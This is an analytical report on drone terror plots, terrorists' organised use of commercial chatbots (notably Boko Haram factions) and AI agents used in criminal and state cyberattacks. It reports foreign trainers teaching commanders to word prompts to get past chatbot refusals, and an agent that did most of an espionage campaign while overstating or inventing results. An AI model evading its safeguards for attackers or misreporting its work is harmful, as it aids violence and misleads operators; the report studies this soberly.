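
The Pennsylvania case is the only one of the seven in which a drone apparently set off towards its target. The FBI and other federal agencies later judged that the operator probably meant to disrupt the electricity supply, and called it the first known case of its kind in the United States. They had not identified the operator, and no suspect has been made public since. Paterson and Khalil blame far-right accelerationists, extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. This is plausible, because such extremists have long urged attacks on the grid, but it remains a guess while the operator is unidentified.

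The British case involved a doctoral student in engineering, Mohamad Al-Bared. Paterson and Khalil write that he was building "kamikaze" drones, while Dass describes a single 3D-printed prototype that he intended to send to Islamic State fighters in conflict zones. A jury convicted him in September 2023, and a judge later gave him a life sentence with a minimum term of 20 years. The case shows that a technically trained sympathiser could build a prototype, but it is weak evidence about attacks in Britain because he meant the drone for use abroad.

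In Tennessee, Skyler Philippi planned to destroy a substation with a drone carrying explosives. Undercover FBI employees gave him what he believed were explosives, much as others had done with Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011, and agents arrested him when the drone was ready to fly. His guilty plea establishes his intent but, as with Ferdaus, it does not show whether he would have found a real supplier.

The Phoenix case is the clearest alleged plan to bomb a civilian crowd from the air. According to Paterson and Khalil, the teenager was inspired by Islamic State and intended to use a drone carrying explosives. The Belgian suspects allegedly wanted to use a drone to carry a "load" to Prime Minister Bart De Wever. Dass notes that one of them studied cybersecurity and another studied defence and security, and that the British plot also involved someone with technical training.

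Police in Queensland seem to have found the most advanced device on the list. Paterson and Khalil report that the seven people arrested had a drone-mounted bomb, homemade guns and 20 kilograms of explosive material. They call this a plot but name no target or motive, and possession of an armed drone isn't enough to show whom its owner wanted to attack.

Some attackers have used drones as cameras and then killed by other means. The gunman who shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 flew a drone near the site that afternoon, then killed a spectator with a rifle. US prosecutors also allege that a former National Guard member, whom undercover officers were watching, used a drone in 2025 to survey a Michigan military base for a planned mass shooting.

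Criminals have carried out drone bombings outside recognised war zones in Mexico and elsewhere. In September 2021, drones dropped explosives on a prison in Guayaquil, Ecuador, during a gang conflict. The attack damaged the roof but injured nobody.

### The alleged plot against the White House fight

Members of an online group allegedly planned to attack an Ultimate Fighting Championship cage-fighting event held on the White House lawn on 14 June 2026. They allegedly planned to set off explosive-laden drones to force an evacuation, then shoot people as they fled. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* sets out the first accusations. The alleged targets included the president, the vice president, the prime minister of Israel and Elon Musk, according to the department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026).

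According to Brown's *Affidavit* (2026), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, the investigation began when the mother of 19-year-old Tycen Proper called the police in Danville, Ohio, on the evening of 10 June. She was alarmed by his gun purchases and the people he was talking to online. His father told officers that Proper had quit his job and spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on guns and equipment. The officers took Proper to hospital, and the sheriff's office contacted the FBI the next day.

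Investigators found plans for the attack in chats on Proper's phone, and he allegedly admitted the plot when FBI agents interviewed him. By 13 June the FBI was searching the homes of other suspects in Missouri and California.

Proper told the agents that the group recruited mainly through TikTok and moved trusted members to encrypted chats. One chat had about 19 people. Their complaints included government corruption, the handling of the Epstein files and data centres' water use. In other conversations, members allegedly discussed killing members of Congress and business executives, or using drones against the power grid.

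It isn't clear who was in charge. Brown quotes one member as confirming that Daniel Eskridge, a 32-year-old from Missouri, was "running the show". But the FBI in Nebraska concluded that another man, Abraham Alvarez, had planned, organised and directed the attack.

The alleged plan called for five teams of three, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. A week before the event, members were still asking each other to contribute to the $1,300 they needed for drones and explosives. One said he could build drones but had no access to explosive materials. Others discussed stealing explosives or finding someone to make them. Alvarez allegedly wrote that he had one drone and was working on more.

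The searches turned up plenty of guns, ammunition and tactical gear, but the Justice Department listed no drones or explosives among the seized items when it announced the first five arrests. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, noted that the complaints described no confirmed explosive drone and far fewer people than the plan required.

Two later arrests strengthened the part of the case that involves drones. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* describes a man in Washington state who allegedly had experience building and flying drones, and a man in Missouri who had allegedly received a 3D printer to make them. Agents found 3D printing equipment at the Missouri man's properties, but the published list of items found there includes no finished drone.

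Press accounts can make the group sound better equipped than this. AP's *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot* reported that members had begun "amassing" explosives, drones and other things. The Justice Department alleged more narrowly that the men conspired to provide things including explosives and drones.

It is also unclear how many of the men would have carried out the attack. One alleged member in West Virginia told the FBI that the group had cancelled the attack on the morning of 12 June. Another set out by car from California on 11 June but denied intending an attack. Prosecutors allege that Chandler Scaggs, one of the planned snipers, was still willing to take part after Proper's arrest and arranged another lift.

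Dominick Gerace, the US attorney for southern Ohio, acknowledged that it would never be clear what could have happened, but thought at least one person had probably been driving to Washington to do something. Scaggs's lawyer saw a "significant disconnect" between the severity of the charges and his client's naivety, according to AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026).

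A trial may not resolve this, because conspiracy charges concern an agreement to commit a crime and steps towards it, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the drones would have worked. On the published evidence, the group was much closer to being able to shoot people than to bomb them from the air. A shooting at a crowded event could still have killed many people. In *Counterterrorism expert warns alleged drone plot reflects emerging '3D security' threat* (2026), a former head of counterterrorism for the Los Angeles police told ABC7 that the plot was among the most dangerous he had seen.

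On 9 July a federal grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted eight men on two conspiracy counts. One, providing material support to terrorists, carries up to 15 years in prison. The other, conspiring to murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official, carries up to life. Proper and Scaggs pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and the judge scheduled their trial for 14 September. No public report of a verdict exists, so the accusations remain unproven.

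Prosecutors have also charged people outside the main case. The Justice Department's *Chicago Man Arrested in Connection With Planned Violent Attack* (2026) describes a 20-year-old who allegedly deleted a messaging app, along with his messages, after an FBI agent phoned him. He is charged with obstruction, not conspiracy. CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event* (2026) calls another man the ninth person charged, apparently not counting the man in Chicago.

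### Informants, working devices and pilots

Undercover agents had a publicly documented role in only one of the seven cases in the table, Nashville. The alleged Michigan plot would be a second. The true number may be higher, because the public accounts of several cases don't explain what first alerted the police. In the UFC case, Brown's affidavit mentions no informant. That is weak evidence by itself, because such an affidavit needs to include only enough to justify an arrest, but the Justice Department also says Proper's parents first alerted the police.

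At least four of the seven cases involved an actual drone: the one that crashed in Pennsylvania, Al-Bared's prototype, Philippi's and the one in Queensland. Alvarez also claimed to own one, which would make five. Queensland is the only case with a reported combination of drone and explosive that did not depend on the FBI, and no public account establishes whether that device would have worked. Philippi and, allegedly, the UFC group had more trouble with explosives than with drones.

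None of the seven plots has any reported connection to AI guidance. The UFC group's alleged plan relied on human pilots, and its members were looking for more. Prosecutors allege that one man received $100 for petrol to drive across the country and collect the "drone operator". AI-assisted guidance might have eased the shortage of pilots, but it would not have supplied explosives or prevented Proper's mother from calling the police.

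A chatbot could in principle have helped with the planning, as chatbots did in some attacks that involved no drones, but written instructions were already available. Dass reports that Islamic State supporters have circulated drone manuals through encrypted channels since April 2024. None of these cases lets us measure what a chatbot would add to those manuals.

### Has the number of plots risen?

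Paterson and Khalil attribute the sharp increase they report in drone plots to cheap, easy-to-use drones, 3D printing, freely shared designs and the example of battlefields such as Ukraine. They also say AI-assisted navigation lowers the barriers, but none of the domestic cases they list includes evidence that a plotter used it.

They give no yearly count. Their dated examples from 2020 to 2025 include one case in 2020, one in 2023, three in 2024 (counting the drone flight before the Butler shooting) and two in 2025. This leaves out the 2021 attack on Iraq's prime minister, because Iraq was still fighting an insurgency. Five of the seven cases were in 2024 or 2025. If plots had been equally likely throughout the six years, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 22, or one in 11 with the Iraqi case included.

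That is some evidence of a rise, but a few missing cases could weaken it. Paterson and Khalil chose examples to illustrate a problem, not to record every case, and recent cases are easier to find. They also cite a 2022 FBI warning that it was tracking several domestic plots to arm drones, none of which is among the seven cases. If three more cases from 2022 were added, five or more of the ten would fall in the last two years by chance about one time in five.

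Dass accepts that most drone plots by lone actors have come to nothing, but he sees a growing intent to use drones. His examples vary widely. Turkish police found drone and bomb-making manuals on a 14-year-old. Indonesian police found a small drone while investigating an alleged plot against the Pope in 2024, though the drone's purpose was unclear. In March 2026 Kuwait arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell that had at least half a dozen commercial drones, and an Islamic State cell in India allegedly received weapons that smugglers had flown over the border.

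Only some of these people planned to attack anyone with a drone. As more people own drones, police will find them in more searches, even if terrorists are no keener to use them as weapons. Their interest has probably still grown, given the new manuals and the number of separate plots since 2024, but how much is unknown.

Dass also argues that a drone attack could cause far more panic than physical damage. The Gatwick shutdown supports his argument about disruption, but it is weaker evidence that such an attack would achieve what a terrorist wants, because panic that fades in a few days may not be worth the risk of a failed plot.

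### Why arrests are a biased sample

Police mostly catch people who reveal themselves to others. Philippi talked to informants and undercover agents. Proper's family noticed his behaviour, and the FBI found the rest of the group through his phone. Somebody who works alone, tells nobody and buys little would leave fewer clues, so the plotters who are arrested are probably more talkative and less competent than plotters overall.

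The Pennsylvania case is the only one in the table in which a drone seems to have flown at its target, and no one was arrested for it. A study based on prosecutions would therefore miss this case, which got further than most of the others, as well as people who built something, failed in private and gave up.

The record may omit plots that were never discovered, but a successful drone bombing of a crowd in Europe or North America would be widely reported. The absence of such reports suggests that few people have had both the will and the ability to carry one out. It is weaker evidence that no one is preparing an attack, or that investigators have not mistaken one for an accident.

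Stings bias the sample in the other direction. Undercover agents can carry a plot further than the suspect could have alone, as may have happened in Nashville, which makes the threat look more advanced than it was. Cases could also increase without any change in the number of plotters, because American state and local police gained new powers against drones in December 2025 and may detect more plots.

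Paterson and Khalil cite some 350 intrusions at about 100 US military installations in 2024 by drones whose operators the authorities could not identify. These flights are good evidence that people can fly drones over guarded places without being caught, but poor evidence of planned attacks, since hobbyists and foreign spies also fly where they shouldn't. During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI told ABC7 that officers had seized 28 drones near two Los Angeles stadiums in less than a week, and that none was connected to a plot.

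## Terrorist use of AI chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Until 2025, most published research described terrorists as using generative AI mainly for propaganda. There is now good evidence that some have also used chatbots to plan attacks and solve technical problems, but much less evidence of how far this helped them. The best-documented cases involve bombs, knives and insurgent raids.

### Why propaganda got the attention

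The first documented use was propaganda. In October 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had evidence that AI was increasing the spread of terrorist propaganda. Ahram Online's *AI-powered terrorism* cites both his statement and a report from the next month by Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorists' use of the internet, that described "early adoption" of the technology. Islamic State operatives later created News Harvest, a series of videos in which computer-generated newsreaders discuss the group's operations. ADF Magazine (2026) quotes an estimate that one person can now make in hours what used to take a team weeks or months.

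In June 2025, GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication" (GNET, 2025). Its examples included Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which was reportedly using AI to edit videos and written messages. A year later, former ISWAP members described specialist AI teams and foreign trainers, and said the training had begun in 2023.

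In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause. He knew of only one case anywhere in which someone seemed to have discussed attack planning with a chatbot. This was the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. By December 2025, GNET (2025) had quoted Hall's statement and listed five more cases.

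Researchers could easily have missed operational use, because a commander's questions to a chatbot are private, while propaganda has to be seen to work. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that groups have reasons to hide their use of AI. She adds that some of their online supporters called the technology un-Islamic, which made jihadists look slower to adopt it than they were. But the older view may have been roughly right about 2023. Most of the use Juelich documented was in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, so terrorists' behaviour had probably changed as well as the evidence.

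### Inside Boko Haram

Boko Haram is the usual name for a jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, ISWAP and JAS. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people. In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Juelich's study of how both factions use AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," one told her, according to ADF Magazine.

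Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) instead places most of them in 2023 and 2024, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the last ones to mid-2025. The likely explanation is that the former members were describing events from 2023 to about mid-2025, and some writers mistook that period for the dates of the interviews.

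The factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Each faction set up AI units of five to 20 people, who questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. The units also managed the accounts and the paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up the ranks. Juelich explains that the leaders rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers with the internet, or often even with phones.

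Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, led by foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The trainers supplied laptops, taught commanders how to word requests and get past refusals, and gave help online afterwards. Former JAS members reported training from other jihadist contacts.

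Juelich told AFP that AI use went well beyond a few curious commanders and that the groups had "really institutionalised it", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. If so, this may matter more than any single piece of advice from a chatbot, because a unit member who gets a refusal or a confusing answer can ask a colleague or a trainer, while a lone plotter may give up. The unit also keeps its knowledge when a member dies or defects. Juelich also infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. This is plausible because the organisation has long shared weapons and drone expertise among its branches, but the direct evidence comes from Nigeria.

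The former members described using AI before, during and after operations. They reported benefits in several areas, though each has another possible explanation.

| Kind of task | Reported benefit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Captured weapons | Quicker identification and repair | Foreign contacts already gave this help, but slowly |
| Explosives | More powerful devices | Long experience and foreign training |
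| Tactics | Fewer losses, through smaller and better-coordinated units | Lessons from earlier defeats |
| Drones | Success in arming them after long experimentation | Internet research and foreign help |

They also mentioned logistics and operational security, but gave fewer examples of results.

The account of captured weapons is the easiest to believe, because the claimed gain is modest and the mechanism is simple. Fighters who seized unfamiliar equipment used to wait for a trainer or for an answer from a contact elsewhere, and now they could ask a chatbot in camp. The tactical claim is less convincing. One former fighter recalled that the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent into an attack, and said it had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. The group might well have reached that conclusion from its losses alone.

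### The drone claim

Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also lists drones among the subjects on which fighters sought advice. According to Juelich's interviewees, AI played a crucial part in ISWAP's success in arming drones. Armed drones were new to the group, though others had already used them in battle. ISWAP had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign assistance, but AI finally gave it the specific answers it needed.

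This is the best-documented link between a terrorist group's use of generative AI and drone attacks. The chatbots reportedly advised people who built and flew the drones, but nothing in the published accounts of the study suggests that AI steered a drone or chose its target.

ACLED's data link ISWAP to ten drone attacks since 2024, soon after the reported AI training began, which fits Juelich's account. But ISWAP was also getting advice on drones from Islamic State's central organisation. If the same network supplied both chatbot lessons and drone expertise, the rise in attacks doesn't show which of them was responsible. Chatbots may have provided the last help ISWAP needed, or the interviewees may have credited chatbots, the newest source of help, with the results of several years of work.

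Summaries of the study also differ on how much it claims. ASIS International quotes a passage saying that improvements in several areas together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", but HSToday says the study does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The quoted passage may describe how several small gains could combine rather than a particular attack. The more cautious claim is better supported, because nobody has shown what ISWAP could have done with only its other sources of help.

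### Eighteen deaths in training

Former members also described failures. ISWAP used AI to help it copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross the trenches around military positions. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

The group apparently still counted this as progress because trenches had become less of an obstacle. An insurgent force that can replace its dead may be able to accept such losses in training, but a lone actor can't, and a small cell would probably fall apart or attract the police long before anyone mastered the skill.

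Other members died while experimenting with explosives after following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich says it is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the people carried them out badly. The deaths suggest AI had not removed the need for trial and error, although one former commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Interviewees also complained of invented answers, refusals and suspended accounts, though they treated the refusals as manageable. They thought their main limitation was a shortage of people with the technical expertise to use AI well.

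### How far to trust the interviews

Several facts support the study's findings. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped her win the trust of people otherwise reluctant to talk. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. They also volunteered embarrassing failures, which would be unlikely if they only wanted to make the group sound formidable. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

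The evidence is still testimony, mostly about events in 2024, and some of the memories were more than a year old when the interviews took place. Former members may also exaggerate what they knew, play down their own part in the violence, or repeat what trainers and commanders told them about AI. Enthusiasm is a particular problem because people impressed by a new tool tend to remember when it worked and credit it with improvements that had other causes.

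No published chat logs support what the interviewees said. Logs would show which questions the units asked, whether the chatbots answered, and whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a web search would have found. Seized laptops could provide some of this evidence, as could the AI companies' records if the companies could identify the units' user accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that interviews like these are "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable combined with company and intelligence data.

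OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards to the Washington Examiner, but in the quoted replies neither company confirmed or disputed what the former members said. Companies have also said that their safeguards have improved since the period Juelich studied. That is a fair point about the age of the evidence, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in 2024, and researchers posing as attackers still obtained harmful answers in 2026.

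The biggest gap is that Juelich does not measure uplift, which would require comparing what the factions did with what they would have done without AI. She acknowledges that many other things affect how powerful a group becomes. Some interviewees reported a fall in the group's own casualties, but even that would be hard for an outsider to confirm, let alone attribute to chatbots.

Al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia, seems to have used AI less than Boko Haram, but a difference between the two groups' results could come from air strikes or policing as easily as from chatbots. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar who has recently worked in Mogadishu, says US air strikes have led al-Shabaab to monitor its members' use of phones and the internet. The group is also passing on drone skills that some of its members learned from the Houthis, and absorbing two new technologies at once is difficult.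 The Somali government uses AI with cameras to track vehicles across the capital, which Bacon says has greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to carry out car bombings.

Bacon estimates that AI has made some groups 5 or 10 percent better at some activities, perhaps 20 percent at most. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the examples from Nigeria and with CSIS's expectation that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich agrees that most of the gains so far are in efficiency, but she worries that small gains may add up until a group can solve a problem that had always stopped it. She gives ISWAP's drones as an example. Some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI has remained conventional.

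The study is strong evidence that Boko Haram used chatbots for military purposes in an organised way, and moderate evidence that this saved the group time and solved some technical problems. It isn't enough to determine how many deaths AI added.

### Plots by individuals and small cells

In cases outside insurgencies, police can sometimes recover an attacker's chatbot history, which can be much stronger evidence of AI use than an interview. ASIS International cites investigators' logs in the case of the Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025.

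GNET's five cases from 2025 are the Las Vegas explosion; the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California; a mass stabbing at a school in Finland; an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers; and a plot that the authorities in Singapore foiled. The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs died, but no victim is known to have died in any of the five cases.

These attackers differed greatly in what they already knew. The Las Vegas attacker was a serving US special forces soldier with years of military training, so a chatbot probably added less to his abilities than it would to a teenager's. Similar chatbot queries can therefore give different attackers very different amounts of uplift.

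Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to a summary of their research in Small Wars Journal. The plotters used AI to speed up research and planning, visualise scenarios and get interactive, step-by-step guidance. Some of the rise would have happened even if AI had given them no help, because more people, including attackers, now use chatbots for everyday questions, and police have learned to look for the records.

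ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (October 2026) is a more systematic analysis. It focuses on operational uses of generative AI in Europe and North America, leaving aside the many people who use it only for propaganda. It reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, then says it analyses twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. The numbers need not conflict, because "at least eleven" is a minimum and only that count has a start date, so the twelfth plot could be from before 2025.

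Whichever number one uses, it covers only some countries, and excludes Boko Haram and three of the cases described here, in Singapore, Israel and India. Even in the countries it covers, the list can include only plots in which someone discovered and disclosed the use of AI. A dozen known plots in nearly two years show that Chail's case is no longer unique, but we can't infer from them what share of plotters use chatbots.

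In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning an attack on a school, allegedly motivated by an extremist ideology. They said the teenager had allegedly used AI in the "potential planning of an attack". That wording could cover anything from a few idle questions to detailed preparation, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

### The Delhi bombing

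A far deadlier case is the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed more than ten people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's claim that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT beforehand to research bomb-making. This is an allegation until a court rules on it.

Even if a court accepts the allegation, how much the chatbot helped would remain uncertain. Indian investigators identified the driver of the car as a doctor and have accused other doctors of belonging to the cell. People with that much education could probably have found and understood technical material without a chatbot. To show uplift, prosecutors or researchers would need evidence that the cell had been stuck on a problem and solved it with ChatGPT. A criminal court can convict someone of a bombing without settling that question.

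The case also shows why totals of deaths "linked to" AI are easy to misread. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) takes the same figures from an article by Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, so it does not corroborate them. The death total includes everyone killed in an attack whose perpetrator had used AI for some operational purpose, whether or not the AI made any difference. The tracker also covers mass violence that isn't terrorism. It is useful evidence that attackers use these tools, but AI could have caused anywhere from none to most of those deaths.

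### Drones and cyberattacks among the known cases

Of the seven cases (GNET's five, the Montreal arrest and the Delhi bombing), five involved bombs or knives, and six have no reported connection to a drone or a cyberattack. The exception is Delhi, where India's National Investigation Agency alleges that one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, modified drones and tried to make rockets for the cell. The ChatGPT research that McElroy describes concerned bomb-making, so it is unclear whether AI had any part in the alleged drone work. Former Boko Haram members described a more direct link between chatbots and drones, but they mostly reported using AI for weapons and tactics that insurgents have relied on for decades. There is no report of the group using AI to attack computers.

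This pattern would arise if attackers took their existing plans to a chatbot. Someone who already intends to build a bomb asks about bombs, and the chatbot may improve the plan without giving the person any reason to switch to a drone. ICCT also mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks and drone attacks, but only as risks that researchers have explored.

Seven cases are too few to rule much out. If a third of all AI-assisted terrorist plots involved drones or cyberattacks, a random sample of seven would still have about a one-in-four chance of including at most one such plot. The seven are also not a random sample. Investigators can easily spot a bombing or a stabbing and then search the attacker's phone, but a cyberattack may leave no known suspect whose phone they can search. Lists of terrorist plots also omit people who break into networks for money, and by 2025 some of those criminals were using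 AI agents for part of the work.

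## AI agents in cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

Known terrorist use of AI consists mostly of questions to chatbots, but criminals and government spies have used AI agents to break into networks. An agent carried out most of at least one large campaign in 2025, and by late 2026 people with little technical skill were using similar agents. None of the published cases involves a terrorist group, and no public investigation has shown that an AI agent caused physical damage at a waterworks, power station or similar site.

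### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data and extort the owners. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in about a month, across government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The attacker threatened to publish the data rather than lock the victims' computers, so the known harm was theft and blackmail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also described a seller of AI-written ransomware, which suggests AI was already helping people who could not have written such software themselves.

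In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the larger claim that spies had used Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state group. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People chose the targets and approved a few key steps. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

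If an agent does 80 to 90 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller because the staff had to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work. The percentage also measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. People still had to decide whom to attack and which results to trust, and a beginner might do both badly.

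Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could check, and some critics called the report marketing. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. The complaint about evidence was fair at the time but is weaker now, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes such evidence for several later cases, and American and British agencies have since reported attacks of the same kind.

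OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described attackers who used AI to speed up old methods but gained no new abilities from it. The two companies' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese campaign also relied on familiar methods and differed mainly in how much of the work AI did.

### Who used AI agents in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five main cyber cases involved spies, criminals and one activist.

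| Attacker | Aim | Reported reach | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine | More than 20 organisations targeted | Most stages; a person made each targeting decision |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data theft and extortion | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other victims | Nearly all the work in one operation |
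| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Espionage | About 50 organisations targeted | Looked for targets and software flaws, partly while its operators were away |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Extortion and access to AI models | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Ran many attacks in parallel with little supervision |
| French-speaking activist | Exposure of people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | Helped to build the software and carry out the intrusions |

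The activist is the closest of the five to a terrorist, being politically motivated and having no known state backing. This one person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a single campaign platform. The activist also built a service that let anyone search tens of millions of stolen entries by name for people affiliated with the movement. Islamic State's best-known hack, by comparison, yielded the details of about 1,300 people and depended on a skilled outsider. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the activist's service to find and attack a person, but such lists, like Islamic State's, are dangerous because they can be used that way.

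The Russian spies stole software for a drone's vision system, among other things. A government's intelligence service was probably behind them, so the theft is weak evidence that armed groups could steal such software the same way. Microsoft had described one of the spies' methods in July 2026, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of how much AI helped, because nobody compared the attackers with similar people who lacked it. The company also chose its most notable cases, so they aren't evidence of what a typical attacker achieves. Anthropic also notes that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious ones. A highly automated attack is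 therefore not necessarily a very harmful one.

No terrorists appear on the list, but this is only moderate evidence that they are not using AI agents this way. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with another company's model or with an open-weight model on their own computer.

### A framework that beginners could use

Until mid-2026, most known attackers had some skill, and several had built their own software around an AI model. ARTEX, a ready-made framework, then made such attacks easier. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it in July for authorised security testing, and criminals were misusing it by August. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some attackers went from choosing a target to holding high-level access in under three hours. The FBI warned that people with minimal technical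 expertise could use the framework to run complex attacks on several targets at once.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and governments used the Artex framework. One set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. The developer withdrew Artex in October and denied responsibility for the crimes, but copies continued to circulate.

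On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to the agency, AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, but it gave the attackers no new kind of ability, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Defenders could detect the attacks fairly easily, though the NCSC expects this may change. The same framework was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

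Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen attackers exploit software flaws more often overall, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because if existing criminals switch to AI agents, AI-assisted attacks become more common even if the total number of attacks stays the same. A rise in the total would be better evidence that AI had brought in new attackers or made existing ones more productive, but no agency has published figures showing such a rise.

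The FBI repeated its warning on 5 December, this time about AI frameworks in general. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, emphasizes automation, while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. The bureau named no victims and gave no number of incidents. One count found more than 8,000 computers that had exposed the framework's control page to the internet between June and November, but some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

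### Water, power, hospitals and transport

In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states at once, though the attack has no established connection with AI. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and ran them by hand (Lyngaas 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones 2026) reported that suspicion had fallen on groups linked to Iran. If that is right, the attack is better evidence of what a government can do than of what an independent group can do.

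*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) discusses the summer's attacks on utilities alongside advances in AI. The firmest public evidence for a connection is an advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued on 19 August. The agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated software against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and similar machinery. They called this an active threat, but the activity they described was reconnaissance and development, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). This is evidence of preparation, not yet of damage. AI also has a smaller role in writing some of an attacker's software than it would in running the intrusion.

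In other cases, attackers got into companies that run essential services but did not stop the services. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they said they could control electric car charging in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim. The FBI lists energy and health care among the sectors that users of the downloadable framework have attacked. No public report connects an AI agent with a patient's death or injury.

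The FBI issued its first alert on 13 November, the same day that flights across the United States were halted for hours and shortly before several big banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that the framework had caused any of these disruptions. Technical faults explained several of them.

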